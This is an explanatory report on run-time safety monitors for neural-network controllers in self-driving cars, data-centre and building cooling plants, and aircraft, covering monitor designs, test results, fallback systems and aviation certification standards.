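A badly trained network can leave a familiar road even in good weather. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) tested this with faulty versions of DAVE-2, produced by changes such as wrong labels in the training data. With one of these networks, the car missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. SelfOracle's error crossed the threshold only after the car had left the road, when the camera image looked unusual.

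ThirdEye, the monitor they propose, reads the driving network's attention maps. Such a map shows how strongly the steering angle *f*(*x*) would respond to a small change in each pixel:

*h*(*x*) = ∂*f*(*x*) / ∂*x*

Single maps fluctuate a lot, so the program averages the maps from 20 slightly noisy copies of each image. The strongest values lie along the edges of the lane in normal driving but spread into the background before a failure. One of the two best versions of ThirdEye measures how much the map changes from one image to the next and raises an alarm if the largest change in a period is too great. Calculating the map requires access to the network's weights, so ThirdEye is not a black-box monitor. An earlier study, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), also found that maps of this kind predicted a steering network's errors better than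 camera images did.

Faulty networks caused two thirds of the 349 failures in the test set. ThirdEye predicted 99 per cent of all the failures, and SelfOracle predicted 86 per cent. The difference was greatest for failures caused by faulty networks. Three seconds before the car left the road, ThirdEye predicted all of these failures, while SelfOracle predicted 54 per cent.

### Disagreement among several networks

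In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024), two members of the group and a co-author tested SelfOracle and ThirdEye again on 265 failures, together with two methods that estimate a network's uncertainty.

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random starting point. Suppose five copies receive the same image and output steering angles of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 3 degrees. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 0.4. If they output −10, −2, 3, 8 and 11 degrees, the variance is 55.6, and the monitor raises an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which processes each image many times with a different random 5 per cent of its neurons switched off each time. The monitor then measures how much the outputs vary.

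The table averages the results for warnings one, two and three seconds before a failure. Each cell gives the share of failures predicted, followed by the share of warnings that were correct:

| Monitor (Grewal and colleagues) | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 95% / 72% | 84% / 44% | 57% / 65% | 79% / 60% |
| ThirdEye | 94% / 19% | 75% / 12% | 95% / 43% | 88% / 24% |
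| Dropout, 32 runs per image | 96% / 22% | 83% / 26% | 95% / 63% | 92% / 37% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% / 42% | 92% / 96% | 95% / 100% | 96% / 79% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% / 100% | 90% / 91% | 93% / 98% | 94% / 96% |

The new test reversed the 2022 ranking of the two older monitors in extreme weather. In 2022, ThirdEye predicted more of these failures than SelfOracle, and a larger share of its warnings was correct. In the new test, both predicted nearly all the failures, but SelfOracle's warnings were correct almost four times as often. Grewal and colleagues had matched the length of each period to the recording's actual frame rate and used the best threshold for each monitor, which for SelfOracle was the 1 per cent setting instead of 5. Such choices can evidently change which monitor looks better. SelfOracle's weakness with faulty networks appeared in both studies, so that result is more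 trustworthy than the ranking in extreme weather.

ThirdEye was also slow, taking about 105 times as long per image as an ensemble. If that ensemble was the smallest one, which took 2.5 milliseconds, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second, too long for a camera that takes ten images a second. SelfOracle took 12.8 milliseconds and the ensemble of 50 took 17.7.

Grewal and colleagues classify ensembles as white-box monitors, meaning monitors with access to the network's internals. Building an ensemble requires the driving network's design and training data, but the alarm depends only on the copies' steering angles. The researchers also trained new, sound networks for the ensembles and apparently ran them on recordings of drives by other networks, including the faulty ones. If so, the ensembles detected these failures without access to the internals of the networks that caused them. The copies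 may have disagreed because the car was already in an unusual position on the road, a change too small to disturb SelfOracle's autoencoder. The strong results for ensembles are therefore weak evidence that a monitor needs access to the internals of the network it checks.

All these results come from one simulator and small networks that only keep a car on an empty track.

### Planned paths on real roads

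Many newer driving networks output a planned path several seconds long, which gives a monitor much more to check than a single steering angle. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested monitors for one such network, VAD, on recordings from real roads. VAD plans six positions over the next three seconds. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took.

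Their black-box monitor is a small neural network that receives 24 numbers: 12 for the planned positions, nine for the car's own motion and three for the driving command, such as a turn to the left. It sees no images. A second monitor reads 512 values from inside the planner, and a third receives both sets. The table gives their scores on the scale from 0.5 to 1:

| Failure (Advani and colleagues) | Plan and car's motion | Planner's internals | Both |
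|---|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.924 | 0.868 | 0.917 |
| Touches the edge of the road | 0.818 | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Passes within 1 m of another road user | 0.703 | 0.705 | – |

The comparison in the top row favours the black-box monitor, because the failure is defined by the same plan that the monitor receives. The other two rows are a stricter test, since the monitor does not receive the road edges or the other road users as inputs. Even in those rows, access to the internals brought no clear improvement. The result was similar for a network that draws a map of the lanes, where a monitor that used only the finished map scored 0.825 and one that read the internals scored 0.780.

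Advani and colleagues also used the planner's own image features to measure how unfamiliar each scene was. This score predicted VAD's failures no better than chance (0.500), so the planner's errors on ordinary recorded roads had little to do with how unusual the scene looked. The score differs from SelfOracle's reconstruction error, but the result suggests why SelfOracle did so well in the simulator. Researchers had caused the failures there by making the weather unfamiliar, so any measure of unfamiliarity was bound to help predict them.

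When the black-box monitor rejects the riskiest 20 per cent of plans, the failure rate falls from 31 per cent overall to 17 per cent among the remaining plans. About 89 per cent of the rejected plans are therefore failures. The two black-box monitors in the runway tests did little better than random rejection, but this monitor had the advantage of training on labelled examples of the planner's own failures. It would probably need new examples for a new planner.

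The study counted a plan as a failure if it differed from a human driver's by 2 metres, but such a plan may still be safe. Nearly a third of VAD's plans failed by this measure. Part of the monitors' success came from recognising turns, where errors are more common. In sharp turns, all the monitors were close to chance at predicting whether the plan would head in the wrong direction. The car in the recordings never followed VAD's plans, so the study could not measure how many accidents the warnings would prevent.

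*EvoEye* (2026) describes a monitor that combines the outputs of a car's perception, prediction, planning and control programs to estimate the risk of a collision within the next few seconds.

### Checks on learned drivers in production

A monitor can also check a planned path directly, without learning from past failures. *Collision Avoidance System With Trajectory Validation* (King, Packer and colleagues, 2022), a patent application from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a secondary system that receives a normal plan and a backup path, such as braking, from the main system. According to the abstract, the secondary system can check whether a path leads to a collision, whether it fits the car's current or previous position and direction, and whether the car can physically follow it. If the normal plan is valid, the car follows it.

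A car travelling at 13 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, needs about 21 metres to stop, so the system must reject a path that leads into an obstacle before the gap shrinks to that distance. A path that begins 2 metres to the left of the car's measured position is inconsistent with that measurement. At that speed, a bend with a radius of 15 metres would require a sideways acceleration of 13² / 15, or 11 metres per second squared, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. Checks like these can detect a bad plan even if the camera image looks normal.

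Zoox (2026) confirms in a description of its safety case that its robotaxis have an independent collision check, which a patent application alone would not show. The check uses its own perception and algorithms to decide whether the planned path is safe or whether to intervene. According to a Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, it processes raw sensor data with a combination of geometric algorithms and deep learning, so it is not purely rule-based. Rules can establish whether a path meets an obstacle, but finding the obstacle in the first place may again need a neural network.

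Waymo, another robotaxi company, also has a separate onboard layer that checks the paths its learned driver produces, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Waymo does not specify whether this layer follows fixed rules. The AI model behind the driver also produces signals for the check, so an error in that model could affect both the path and the check. Zoox's separate perception reduces this risk, unless both systems rely on the same faulty sensor. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software warned of the risks of relying on a single end-to-end system, in which one learned model does all the driving.

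NVIDIA's design is closer to the Simplex architecture. In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) shows a conventional system, with separate perception, prediction and planning, running beside an end-to-end model. The car's controls receive either the model's plan, once validated, or a fallback plan. The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a version of this design, and NVIDIA calls the conventional system in that car a "parallel classical safety stack".

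In describing their checks, these companies do not say how often the checks intervene, how many dangerous plans they miss or how many interventions are unnecessary. Zoox combines all its risks in an estimate of the miles driven per collision, injury and death, but The Next Web (2026) reports that the company does not publish its fleet's current figure. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) adds that the safety case rests on the company's own method and assumptions and is not an independent certification. The designs show that companies consider a separate check worthwhile, but there is no public measurement of how well one works.

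A collision check also misses some bad plans. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. If the lanes beside it are clear, a purely geometric check would accept a path past the fire, although the car should turn round or take another route.

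## Neural networks that run cooling plants

The neural networks that run large cooling plants issue commands every five minutes, and the plants take minutes more to respond. A monitor therefore has time to check each command twice and return control to conventional rules before a bad setting takes full effect. By comparison, a robotaxi's collision check may have only a second or two to stop a dangerous plan.

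In a cooling plant, machines called chillers cool water, pumps send it around a building or data centre, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. A conventional control program normally decides which machines run and sets targets, called setpoints, for temperatures and flows. Simpler controllers in the machines maintain those setpoints. The neural network takes over only the choice of machines and setpoints.

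### Safeguards in Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre staff applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes its successor, which controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program selects the combination that should use the least energy within the safety limits and sends it to the plant.

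The data centre's operators set the safety limits. The cloud program checks its chosen settings against the operators' list, and the local control system checks them again against its own list before acting. A limit on a setting itself, such as a minimum water temperature, works as a black-box monitor because it compares the network's output with a fixed number. Checking a limit on a future temperature depends on the network, because the program must first predict that temperature, and a wrong prediction can let a dangerous command through.

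The local check can still catch a bad command if the cloud program has a bug or the connection garbles the message. Its value depends on how independent the two lists are. If each check misses 1 per cent of bad commands and the misses are unrelated, both miss one in 10,000. If a tenth of the cloud's misses come from a mistake that both lists share, such as a wrong figure from the same engineer, both miss about 11 in 10,000.

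The program also discards any action with a low confidence estimate. This safeguard depends on the network, because the estimate comes from the network's own predictions.

Another black-box monitor tracks the plant itself. If the AI system breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state, falling back on the on-site rules that the industry already uses. The transfer is gradual to prevent sudden changes. Operators can also take over at any time. Gamble and Gao do not report how often any of these safeguards were used.

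### Limits written with the plant's staff

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted the data-centre system for commercial buildings. They worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building-management systems, and tested the adapted system at a university and in a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

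Their system uses an ensemble of ten networks and retrains them every day. At each step it generates up to 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which respect 59 limits on the settings themselves. Another 24 limits apply to future sensor readings. For an upper limit *u*, the system keeps a combination only if

*μ* + *σ* ≤ *u*,

where *μ* is the ten networks' average prediction of the highest reading over the next 15 minutes and *σ* is the standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose the limit is 45°F (7.2°C) and the average prediction is 44.3°F. If *σ* is 0.5, the total is 44.8 and the combination passes. If *σ* is 1.0, the total is 45.3 and the system discards it.

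Early versions of the networks often ignored the proposed settings and made predictions from the plant's current state alone, because the conventional program had rarely varied those settings in the training data. Ten such networks could agree closely while all of them predicted the effect of a new setting incorrectly. The team detected the problem by testing the networks against known relationships. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (roughly 700 kilowatts). These tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

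Writing the limits was slow work. Facility managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to express every rule in mathematical form. One limit on a temperature *t*₁ was

*t*₁ ≤ min(*h*₃, 3 + max(*h*₁, min(*l*₁, *l*₁ + (*h*₁ − *l*₁)/(*h*₂ − *l*₂) × (*o*₁ − *l*₂)))).

Luo and colleagues say only that the other symbols are measurements and values chosen by the managers. The formula seems to set a limit that changes with another reading, perhaps the outdoor temperature *o*₁. With invented values of 50 for *l*₁, 42 for *h*₁, 60 for *l*₂ and 80 for *h*₂, and a high enough cap *h*₃, the limit would be 53°F when it is 60°F outside, 49°F at 70°F and 45°F at 80°F.

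Some limits conflicted and left no permitted combination, so the conventional program took over again. Others were too strict. The team found several of these when the conventional program took actions that the limits ruled out for the network, and then worked with Trane to relax them.

### A setting that passes the range check

At one site, the chilled-water setpoint could lie anywhere from 40 to 52°F (4.4 to 11.1°C), and chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose the setpoint is 44°F and the network recommends 50°F, which passes the range check. The load on the chillers in tons is

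flow × (temperature of returning water − setpoint) / 24,

with the flow in US gallons per minute and the temperatures in °F. If the flow is 1,200 and the water returns at 54°F, the load is 500 tons. If each chiller can supply 400 tons, two must run.

Raising the setpoint to 50°F immediately cuts the load to 200 tons, so one chiller switches off. But the building still produces as much heat as before, so the returning water gradually warms. The table compares this sudden change with raising the setpoint by 1°F at a time, on the assumption that the returning water warms by 1°F every five minutes.

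| Minutes after the change | Returning water (°F) | Load after a jump to 50°F (tons) | Chillers needed | Load with steps of 1°F (tons) | Chillers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 200 | 1 | 450 | 2 |
| 10 | 56 | 300 | 1 | 450 | 2 |
| 20 | 58 | 400 | 1 | 450 | 2 |
| 25 | 59 | 450 | 2 | 450 | 2 |
| 30 | 60 | 500 | 2 | 500 | 2 |

After the jump, the plant needs the second chiller again within 25 minutes, which breaks the two-hour limit. A rate limit of 1°F per five-minute step would have prevented this by rejecting the jump.

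The cycling check has to act before the chiller switches off, because blocking only the restart would leave the remaining chiller overloaded for more than an hour and a half. The monitor must therefore establish that one chiller will be enough for the next two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. For this decision, Luo and colleagues replaced the networks with fixed rules based on engineering knowledge and past data.

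Google has also built rate limits directly into a controller. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a system that uses a linear model instead of a neural network to adjust fans and valves every 30 seconds. It limits each change because large ones may wear out the hardware. The new setting is

*u* = max(*u*_min, min(*u*_max, *u*_previous + Δ × tanh(*z*))).

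The program can choose any number *z*, but tanh(*z*) always lies between −1 and 1. The setting therefore cannot change by more than Δ or leave its range.

### Sensors that drift or stick

The buildings' data contained missing readings, impossible values, sudden jumps and readings stuck on one number. Some sensors used different units from the constants in the limits. Automatic checks found many of these faults during operation, and the system filled short gaps with recent readings. The team found other faults only by watching the system closely or by investigating why it had lost control of the plant.

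Sensor drift can make a monitor miss a violation. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the master sensor on the shared supply pipe. The plant's 45°F limit was checked against the master sensor, so the network learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which made the master sensor read 45. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful correction for a badly calibrated sensor. But if the master sensor had been the faulty one, the water would have been at 47°F and the monitor would have raised no alarm. A network that saves energy by operating close to a limit will tend to exploit any error in the sensor used to enforce it.

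Comparing sensors can detect drift over several months, which a rate check cannot. When only one chiller is running, its sensor and the master sensor should give almost the same reading. Lazic and colleagues reduce the effect of a failed sensor by using the median reading from a group of nearby sensors. If five sensors read 22, 22, 23, 23 and 60°C, their mean is 30°C but their median is 23°C.

### Measuring the energy savings

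Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned system and Trane's conventional program for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each switch so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned system used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the larger saving was at the mixed-use complex.

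The comparison was demanding because engineers had tuned the conventional program beforehand. However, the savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy loads, so tests run between the warm and cool seasons cannot establish the saving for a whole year. Both controllers sometimes broke the limits on sensor readings, at similar rates, partly because some limits were too tight. Luo and colleagues don't report how often the monitors returned control to the conventional program.

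The evidence for Google's larger savings is weaker. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 to around 30 per cent over nine months, but they measure it against performance before the AI system took control. Other changes at the data centres could account for part of the improvement.

### Slow changes and a ready fallback

NASA's floating limiter had to contain a faulty command within a tenth of a second. Cooling faults usually develop more slowly, partly because temperatures along the server racks take time to respond to fans and valves. Suppose a bad setpoint would eventually warm the air by 3°C, and the warming after *t* minutes is

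3 × (1 − e^(−*t*/15)).

The air is 0.9°C warmer after five minutes and 1.9°C warmer after fifteen. If the limit is 2°C above normal, a monitor that reads the temperature every five minutes takes three readings before the air reaches the limit. The monitor can therefore ignore a single odd reading and still act in time.

The fallback is also easier to provide than in flight. The conventional program has already run the plant, and it needs no difficult manoeuvre to take over. In the commercial buildings, it resumed control automatically if the learned system broke a limit by too much or found no permitted action. A Trane operator then had to switch the learned system back on. False alarms mainly waste energy. If they kept a system that saves 13 per cent switched off for a tenth of the time, the average saving would fall to 11.7 per cent. Engineers can therefore set tighter limits than they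 could on an aircraft.

Slow dynamics also mean that a temperature can keep rising after the fallback takes over, because warm water is already in the pipes. The alarm limit has to be low enough to allow for this rise, or the monitor has to use predicted temperatures.

AI computing is reducing the time available to react. Talib (2025), in *The intelligent loop*, warns that large AI clusters cause frequent, unpredictable swings in cooling demand and can make chillers switch on and off too often. If the time constant in the example were 3 minutes instead of 15, the air would pass the limit after 3.3 minutes, before the next five-minute reading. Talib also asks whether a plant should always be able to run safely without AI, even if less efficiently. A plant that needed a network's forecasts to start its chillers in time would no longer have an adequate fallback.

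### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

Talib reports that Google, Meta and Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre use AI to control cooling, while Microsoft is running pilots. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues tested a learned controller for 2,000 hours in a working data centre (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). It saved 14 to 21 per cent of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. If violations occur independently, though, 2,000 hours without one is still compatible with a true rate of about one a month.

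Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes a learning system that makes small changes to a data centre's airflow, and calls guardrails essential. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes replacing an unsafe command with the nearest safe one, much as the filters for aircraft do. It also proposes testing new controllers on a simulated copy of the plant before deployment. NTT Data and Daikin have launched a trial of AI cooling control, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

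*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that only 31 per cent of operators would let AI choose settings such as cooling setpoints within fixed ranges, down from 35 per cent in 2025. *Lack of trust will hinder adoption of AI-based controls* (Smolaks, 2025) lists loss of control, opaque decisions and unclear accountability among operators' objections.

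Critics also question the evidence for savings. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could save. The industry still cites Google's 2016 figure of up to 40 per cent. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

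None of these accounts describes an outage caused by a learned cooling controller. Vigilent, which has used machine learning to control cooling since 2008, told Smolaks that its product had never caused one, because its fail-safes switch to full cooling if the AI has a problem. This is the company's own account, and the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Donnellan and colleagues found that the few organisations with experience of AI designed for data centres are reluctant to share their results for fear of losing a competitive advantage.

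## What aviation rules ask of a monitor

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator that a learned controller and its safeguards can be trusted before using them. Engineers normally provide evidence for software by writing down what it must do and tracing its code back to those requirements. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, explains that nobody can trace a network's weights in this way. With run-time assurance, the manufacturer instead presents most of the evidence for the monitor and the fallback, which limit the harm the network can do.

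### The parts that must be trusted

ASTM International, another standards organisation, set out this approach for aircraft in its standard practice F3269, most fully in the 2021 edition. The standard is about "complex functions", which engineers cannot verify to the level their job requires. A neural network is one example. Fenn and colleagues, who cite the standard, describe the parts of such a system:

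| Part | Job | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Computes the normal command | No, or less than the rest |
| Input assurance | Checks and cleans the raw sensor data | Yes |
| Monitors | Detect invalid inputs, abnormal outputs or faulty execution | Yes |
| Switch | Selects the network's command or the fallback's | Yes |
| One or more fallbacks | Keep the aircraft in a safe state after an alarm | Yes |

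Everything except the complex function forms a trusted "wrapper". Engineers therefore need an exact specification of what the monitor must detect, evidence that the program meets it, and inputs they can trust. They also have to show that an alarm leaves enough time for the switch and the fallback to work.

### Assurance levels

Aviation has five development assurance levels (DALs), from A, the strictest, to E. A function's level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check it and what evidence they must provide. Level A applies to functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Failure rates have separate targets, set per flight hour.

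A network that works alone has to meet the full requirements of its function. With a monitor, designers can divide those requirements between the network and the monitor. In a typical arrangement for conventional software, the monitor has to meet level A, while the complex function only has to meet level C. If the aircraft needs a fallback, it also has to meet level A.

Fenn and colleagues list three conditions for giving a neural network the same relief. The network must still reach at least level C, the monitor must detect all of the network's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the network may disable the monitor. They think engineers could meet the last condition by keeping the network and the monitor apart, for example on separate computers, but doubt whether engineers can meet the first two.

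Designers can also claim the relief only once. If they have already lowered the level of an automatic taxiing system because an independent system does the same job, they cannot use a monitor to justify lowering the network's level again.

Used together, the three monitors in the runway experiment removed only about half of the hazard, far short of the requirement to detect every failure.

### How much a monitor may miss

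Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours, and the target is at most one accident in 10 million hours. If every undetected error causes an accident and the fallback always works, the monitor may miss one error in 10,000:

(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 10,000,000.

A real fallback sometimes fails, and false alarms also bring it into use. The accident rate per hour is then

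*λ* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *b*] + *f* × *b*,

where *λ* is the network's rate of dangerous errors, *m* is the share the monitor misses, *b* is the chance that the fallback fails when it takes over, and *f* is the rate of false alarms. With *λ* fixed at one error in 1,000 hours, some invented values give:

| Errors missed | Fallback failures | False alarms | Accidents in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
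| 1 in 10,000 | none | any number | 1 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | none | 1 |
| none | 1 in 1,000 | none | 10 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100 hours | 6 |

In the third row, even a perfect monitor leaves ten times the allowed number of accidents because the fallback is too weak. In the last row, false alarms cause five of the six accidents, although the network was working properly each time. A fallback with almost no risk, such as stopping on an empty taxiway, would make false alarms matter far less.

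Adding a monitor doesn't make the accident target easier to prove by flying. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses no more than one error in 10,000, engineers need to see it catch about 30,000 errors without a miss. If the network makes one error per 1,000 flight hours, that would take 30 million hours. Testing the whole aircraft against the accident target would take just as long.

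A monitor's advantage is that engineers can gather other kinds of evidence about it. They can insert 30,000 artificial errors in a simulator, as NASA did on a smaller scale with hardovers for its F-15. They can also prove that a short program always raises an alarm when a value passes a limit. Both methods depend on the engineers thinking of the right errors and limits.

The network's own error rate is also uncertain. According to Fenn and colleagues, engineers have no widely accepted way to determine how often a learned component fails. They note that the European regulator EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, claimed in a 2020 report to have determined such rates but did not make the explanation of their method public. If the network in the example actually failed once in 100 hours, the monitor could be allowed to miss only one error in 100,000.

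### One bad camera

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the network does. Suppose both use the same camera, and one in 100 of the network's dangerous errors comes from a dirty lens that also blinds the monitor. The monitor still catches all but one in 10,000 of the other errors. The share it misses is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.0101,

or about one in 99. The result is 101 accidents in 10 million hours instead of one. Improving the monitor's program would hardly help, because even if it caught every other error, 100 of those accidents would remain. If the fallback steered by the same camera, it would fail at the same moment, and then even an alarm would be useless.

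A second, independent sensor helps much more. Suppose a simple check with its own sensor catches 99 per cent of the network's errors, whatever their cause. It would be a poor monitor by itself, but together the two checks miss 0.0101 × 0.01 of the errors, or about one in 9,900. That brings the accident rate almost back to the target. But the second sensor must not share the first one's weaknesses. Another camera behind the same dirty window would add very little, and fog can disturb a camera and a laser scanner at once.

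The same problem affects Jha and colleagues' proposal that the monitor use the network's sensors to model the surroundings. The monitor would have better data, but a fault in those sensors could cause errors in both the monitor and the network.

### Monitors that are themselves learned

Fenn and colleagues object that many monitors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are themselves built with machine learning. SelfOracle's autoencoder is one example. If engineers cannot verify the steering network to level A, they will have the same trouble verifying the autoencoder, which the safety argument now depends on. Two networks trained on the same images may also fail on the same scenes, which is the same problem that a shared camera creates.

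Simpler monitors also have gaps. Rules on operating conditions cover only what their writers thought of, and the network still fails on some inputs that look familiar.

One approach is to monitor the output, since a wrong command may be recognisable whatever caused it. Such a monitor works without information about how the network turns inputs into outputs, but engineers have to define which outputs are safe. That is easier for a command to a jet, because a program can predict the jet's path, than for a report that the runway is clear. Auto GCAS, which Fenn and colleagues cite as strong evidence for run-time assurance, has the advantage of a predictable flight path.

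A separate sensor that measures the surroundings, such as a light meter, needs only a fixed limit and no learning. It covers only the conditions someone has identified. For a level A monitor, the evidence showing that low light is harmful and how low is too low must also meet level A.

A learned monitor is sometimes an option. If engineers can state its decision rule precisely, they may be able to prove that the network follows it. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Reluplex, a verification program, proved ten properties of early collision-avoidance networks. Its computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network, so it is practical for a small monitor but not for a large image model. Fenn and colleagues also suggest dividing the complex function among several simple models, each with a simple monitor, but warn that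 keeping the monitors consistent and synchronised could cancel the benefit.

### Data that hide the fault

Before most networks receive a camera image, a conventional program resizes it, adjusts its brightness and fills in missing values. Since a monitor performs similar checks, designers may be tempted to put it after this program to save some computation.

Suppose a failing camera delivers images with an average brightness of 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. The preparation program stretches the values until the average is 120, as in the training images. A brightness monitor placed after the program would measure 120 and accept the image, although the details lost in the dark are still missing. If the camera freezes and the program fills the gap with the last good image, a monitor placed there would keep receiving images that look healthy.

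A monitor at assurance level A also cannot rely on data from a preparation program at level C. Either the program has to meet level A, which is expensive, or the monitor loses the extra trust that justified the arrangement.

Fenn and colleagues solve this by splitting the preparation in two. A highly assured program checks the raw data before they reach either the network or the monitor. Routine steps such as adjusting the brightness remain on the network's side, where a lower level of assurance is enough. The monitor in the example would then measure 30 and reject the image.

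Checking the raw data creates a timing problem, because the monitor has to match each output to the right input. If the network takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, an aircraft landing at 70 metres per second has moved 14 metres by the time the output arrives. A monitor that compares this output with the latest sensor reading could flag a correct output as wrong, or accept a wrong one that happens to fit the new position.

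### Listing every known error

Instead of a learned monitor, Christensen and colleagues use a "safety net", a list of the inputs that a particular network gets wrong. Their example is ACAS X, a future collision-avoidance system that advises pilots how to turn or climb. Engineers have calculated the right advice for each situation and stored it in a table. But the table for horizontal manoeuvres takes more than 2 gigabytes even after heavy reduction, and a current flight computer may have only 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can reproduce most of the table in much less space.

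The researchers run the network on every situation in a simplified version of the table and compare its advice with the correct entry. Wherever the two differ, they store the correct entry in a smaller table. In flight, a program checks the small table first. If the situation is there, the program returns the stored advice. Otherwise it uses the network's. In the best designs, the network was right at least 97 per cent of the time. The network and small table together were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

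This black-box monitor has no missed detections on the situations in the table, which the researchers can show by checking every one. The guarantee applies only to points on a grid, so it covers a real aircraft between two points only if the system first rounds the situation to one of them. An earlier version by other researchers covered continuous regions between the points, but only for one combination of aircraft speeds. Retraining the network changes its errors, so engineers would have to build a new list.

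Fenn and colleagues examined that earlier version and were not convinced that it reduces the burden of proof. The network gives the final answer in most situations, so it needs the same assurance as the whole function, and the requirement cannot drop from level A to level C. They see the main benefit as savings in memory and power. Christensen and colleagues would answer that a complete comparison with the specification is the strongest possible evidence. That seems right for a problem with a finite table of correct answers, but a complete comparison is not feasible for a camera network. Even black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels have 2²⁵⁶ variants, far too many to check.

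### EASA's objectives for monitoring

EASA has turned the idea of monitoring into objectives for manufacturers. Its most recent guidance text, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, appeared in June 2026 and builds on Issue 02 of March 2024. In Issue 02, EASA expects a system to be able to monitor four things and to record the results:

| What the system monitors | Example from the earlier cases |
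|---|---|
| Whether each input is within its permitted range | DLR's drone flies between 20 and 50 metres above the ground |
| Whether the inputs follow the expected distribution | DLR compares four image statistics with those of the training images |
| Whether the outputs stay within the specified performance | The corners reported by a landing network form a possible view of the runway |
| Whether the network's confidence is high enough | The landing network states an uncertainty for each corner |

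The first two are the conditions of the operational design domain (ODD). Checking the distribution as well as the range matters because a drone allowed to fly at 20 to 50 metres might spend a whole day at 49, where the engineers had few training images. Every altitude reading would be in range, but the network's measured performance would no longer be a good guide to how well it works there.

These objectives don't set a maximum rate of missed detections or false alarms. A manufacturer has to derive those limits from the safety assessment of the particular aircraft, much as in the calculations above. EASA also lists categories of change to a learned system and expects manufacturers to address the monitoring objectives again for each one, even where they may reuse other evidence from an earlier project.

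The confidence check is the weakest of the four if the network supplies its own confidence score. Fenn and colleagues discuss a related design for cars, in which a system replaces an uncertain estimate with a safe worst-case value. If a network estimates the grip between tyres and road at 0.6, a car travelling at 30 metres per second would need about 76 metres to stop. If the network reports that estimate with very low confidence, the system assumes a grip of 0.2 instead and allows 229 metres. But if the network reports 0.6 with high confidence on an icy road, the system keeps the estimate and the car brakes far too late.

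A variant of this design accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky. Fenn and colleagues doubt that this would be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, because aviation's fail-safe design principles require margins for unforeseen conditions. Judging the situation may also require the same perception that the system is supposed to check.

EASA (2026) announced that Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent during the operation. Advanced automation makes the fallback harder to design, because there may be no pilot to take over after an alarm.

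EASA also wants monitoring to continue over a system's whole life. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking manufacturers how they will detect declining performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after a system enters service. A check on single inputs can miss these slow changes. If a camera's images become 1 per cent darker each month, no image differs noticeably from the one before, but after two years the brightness has fallen by about a fifth.

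The same paper applies the reasoning behind run-time assurance to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such a check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk.

### Unfamiliar inputs in traffic detection

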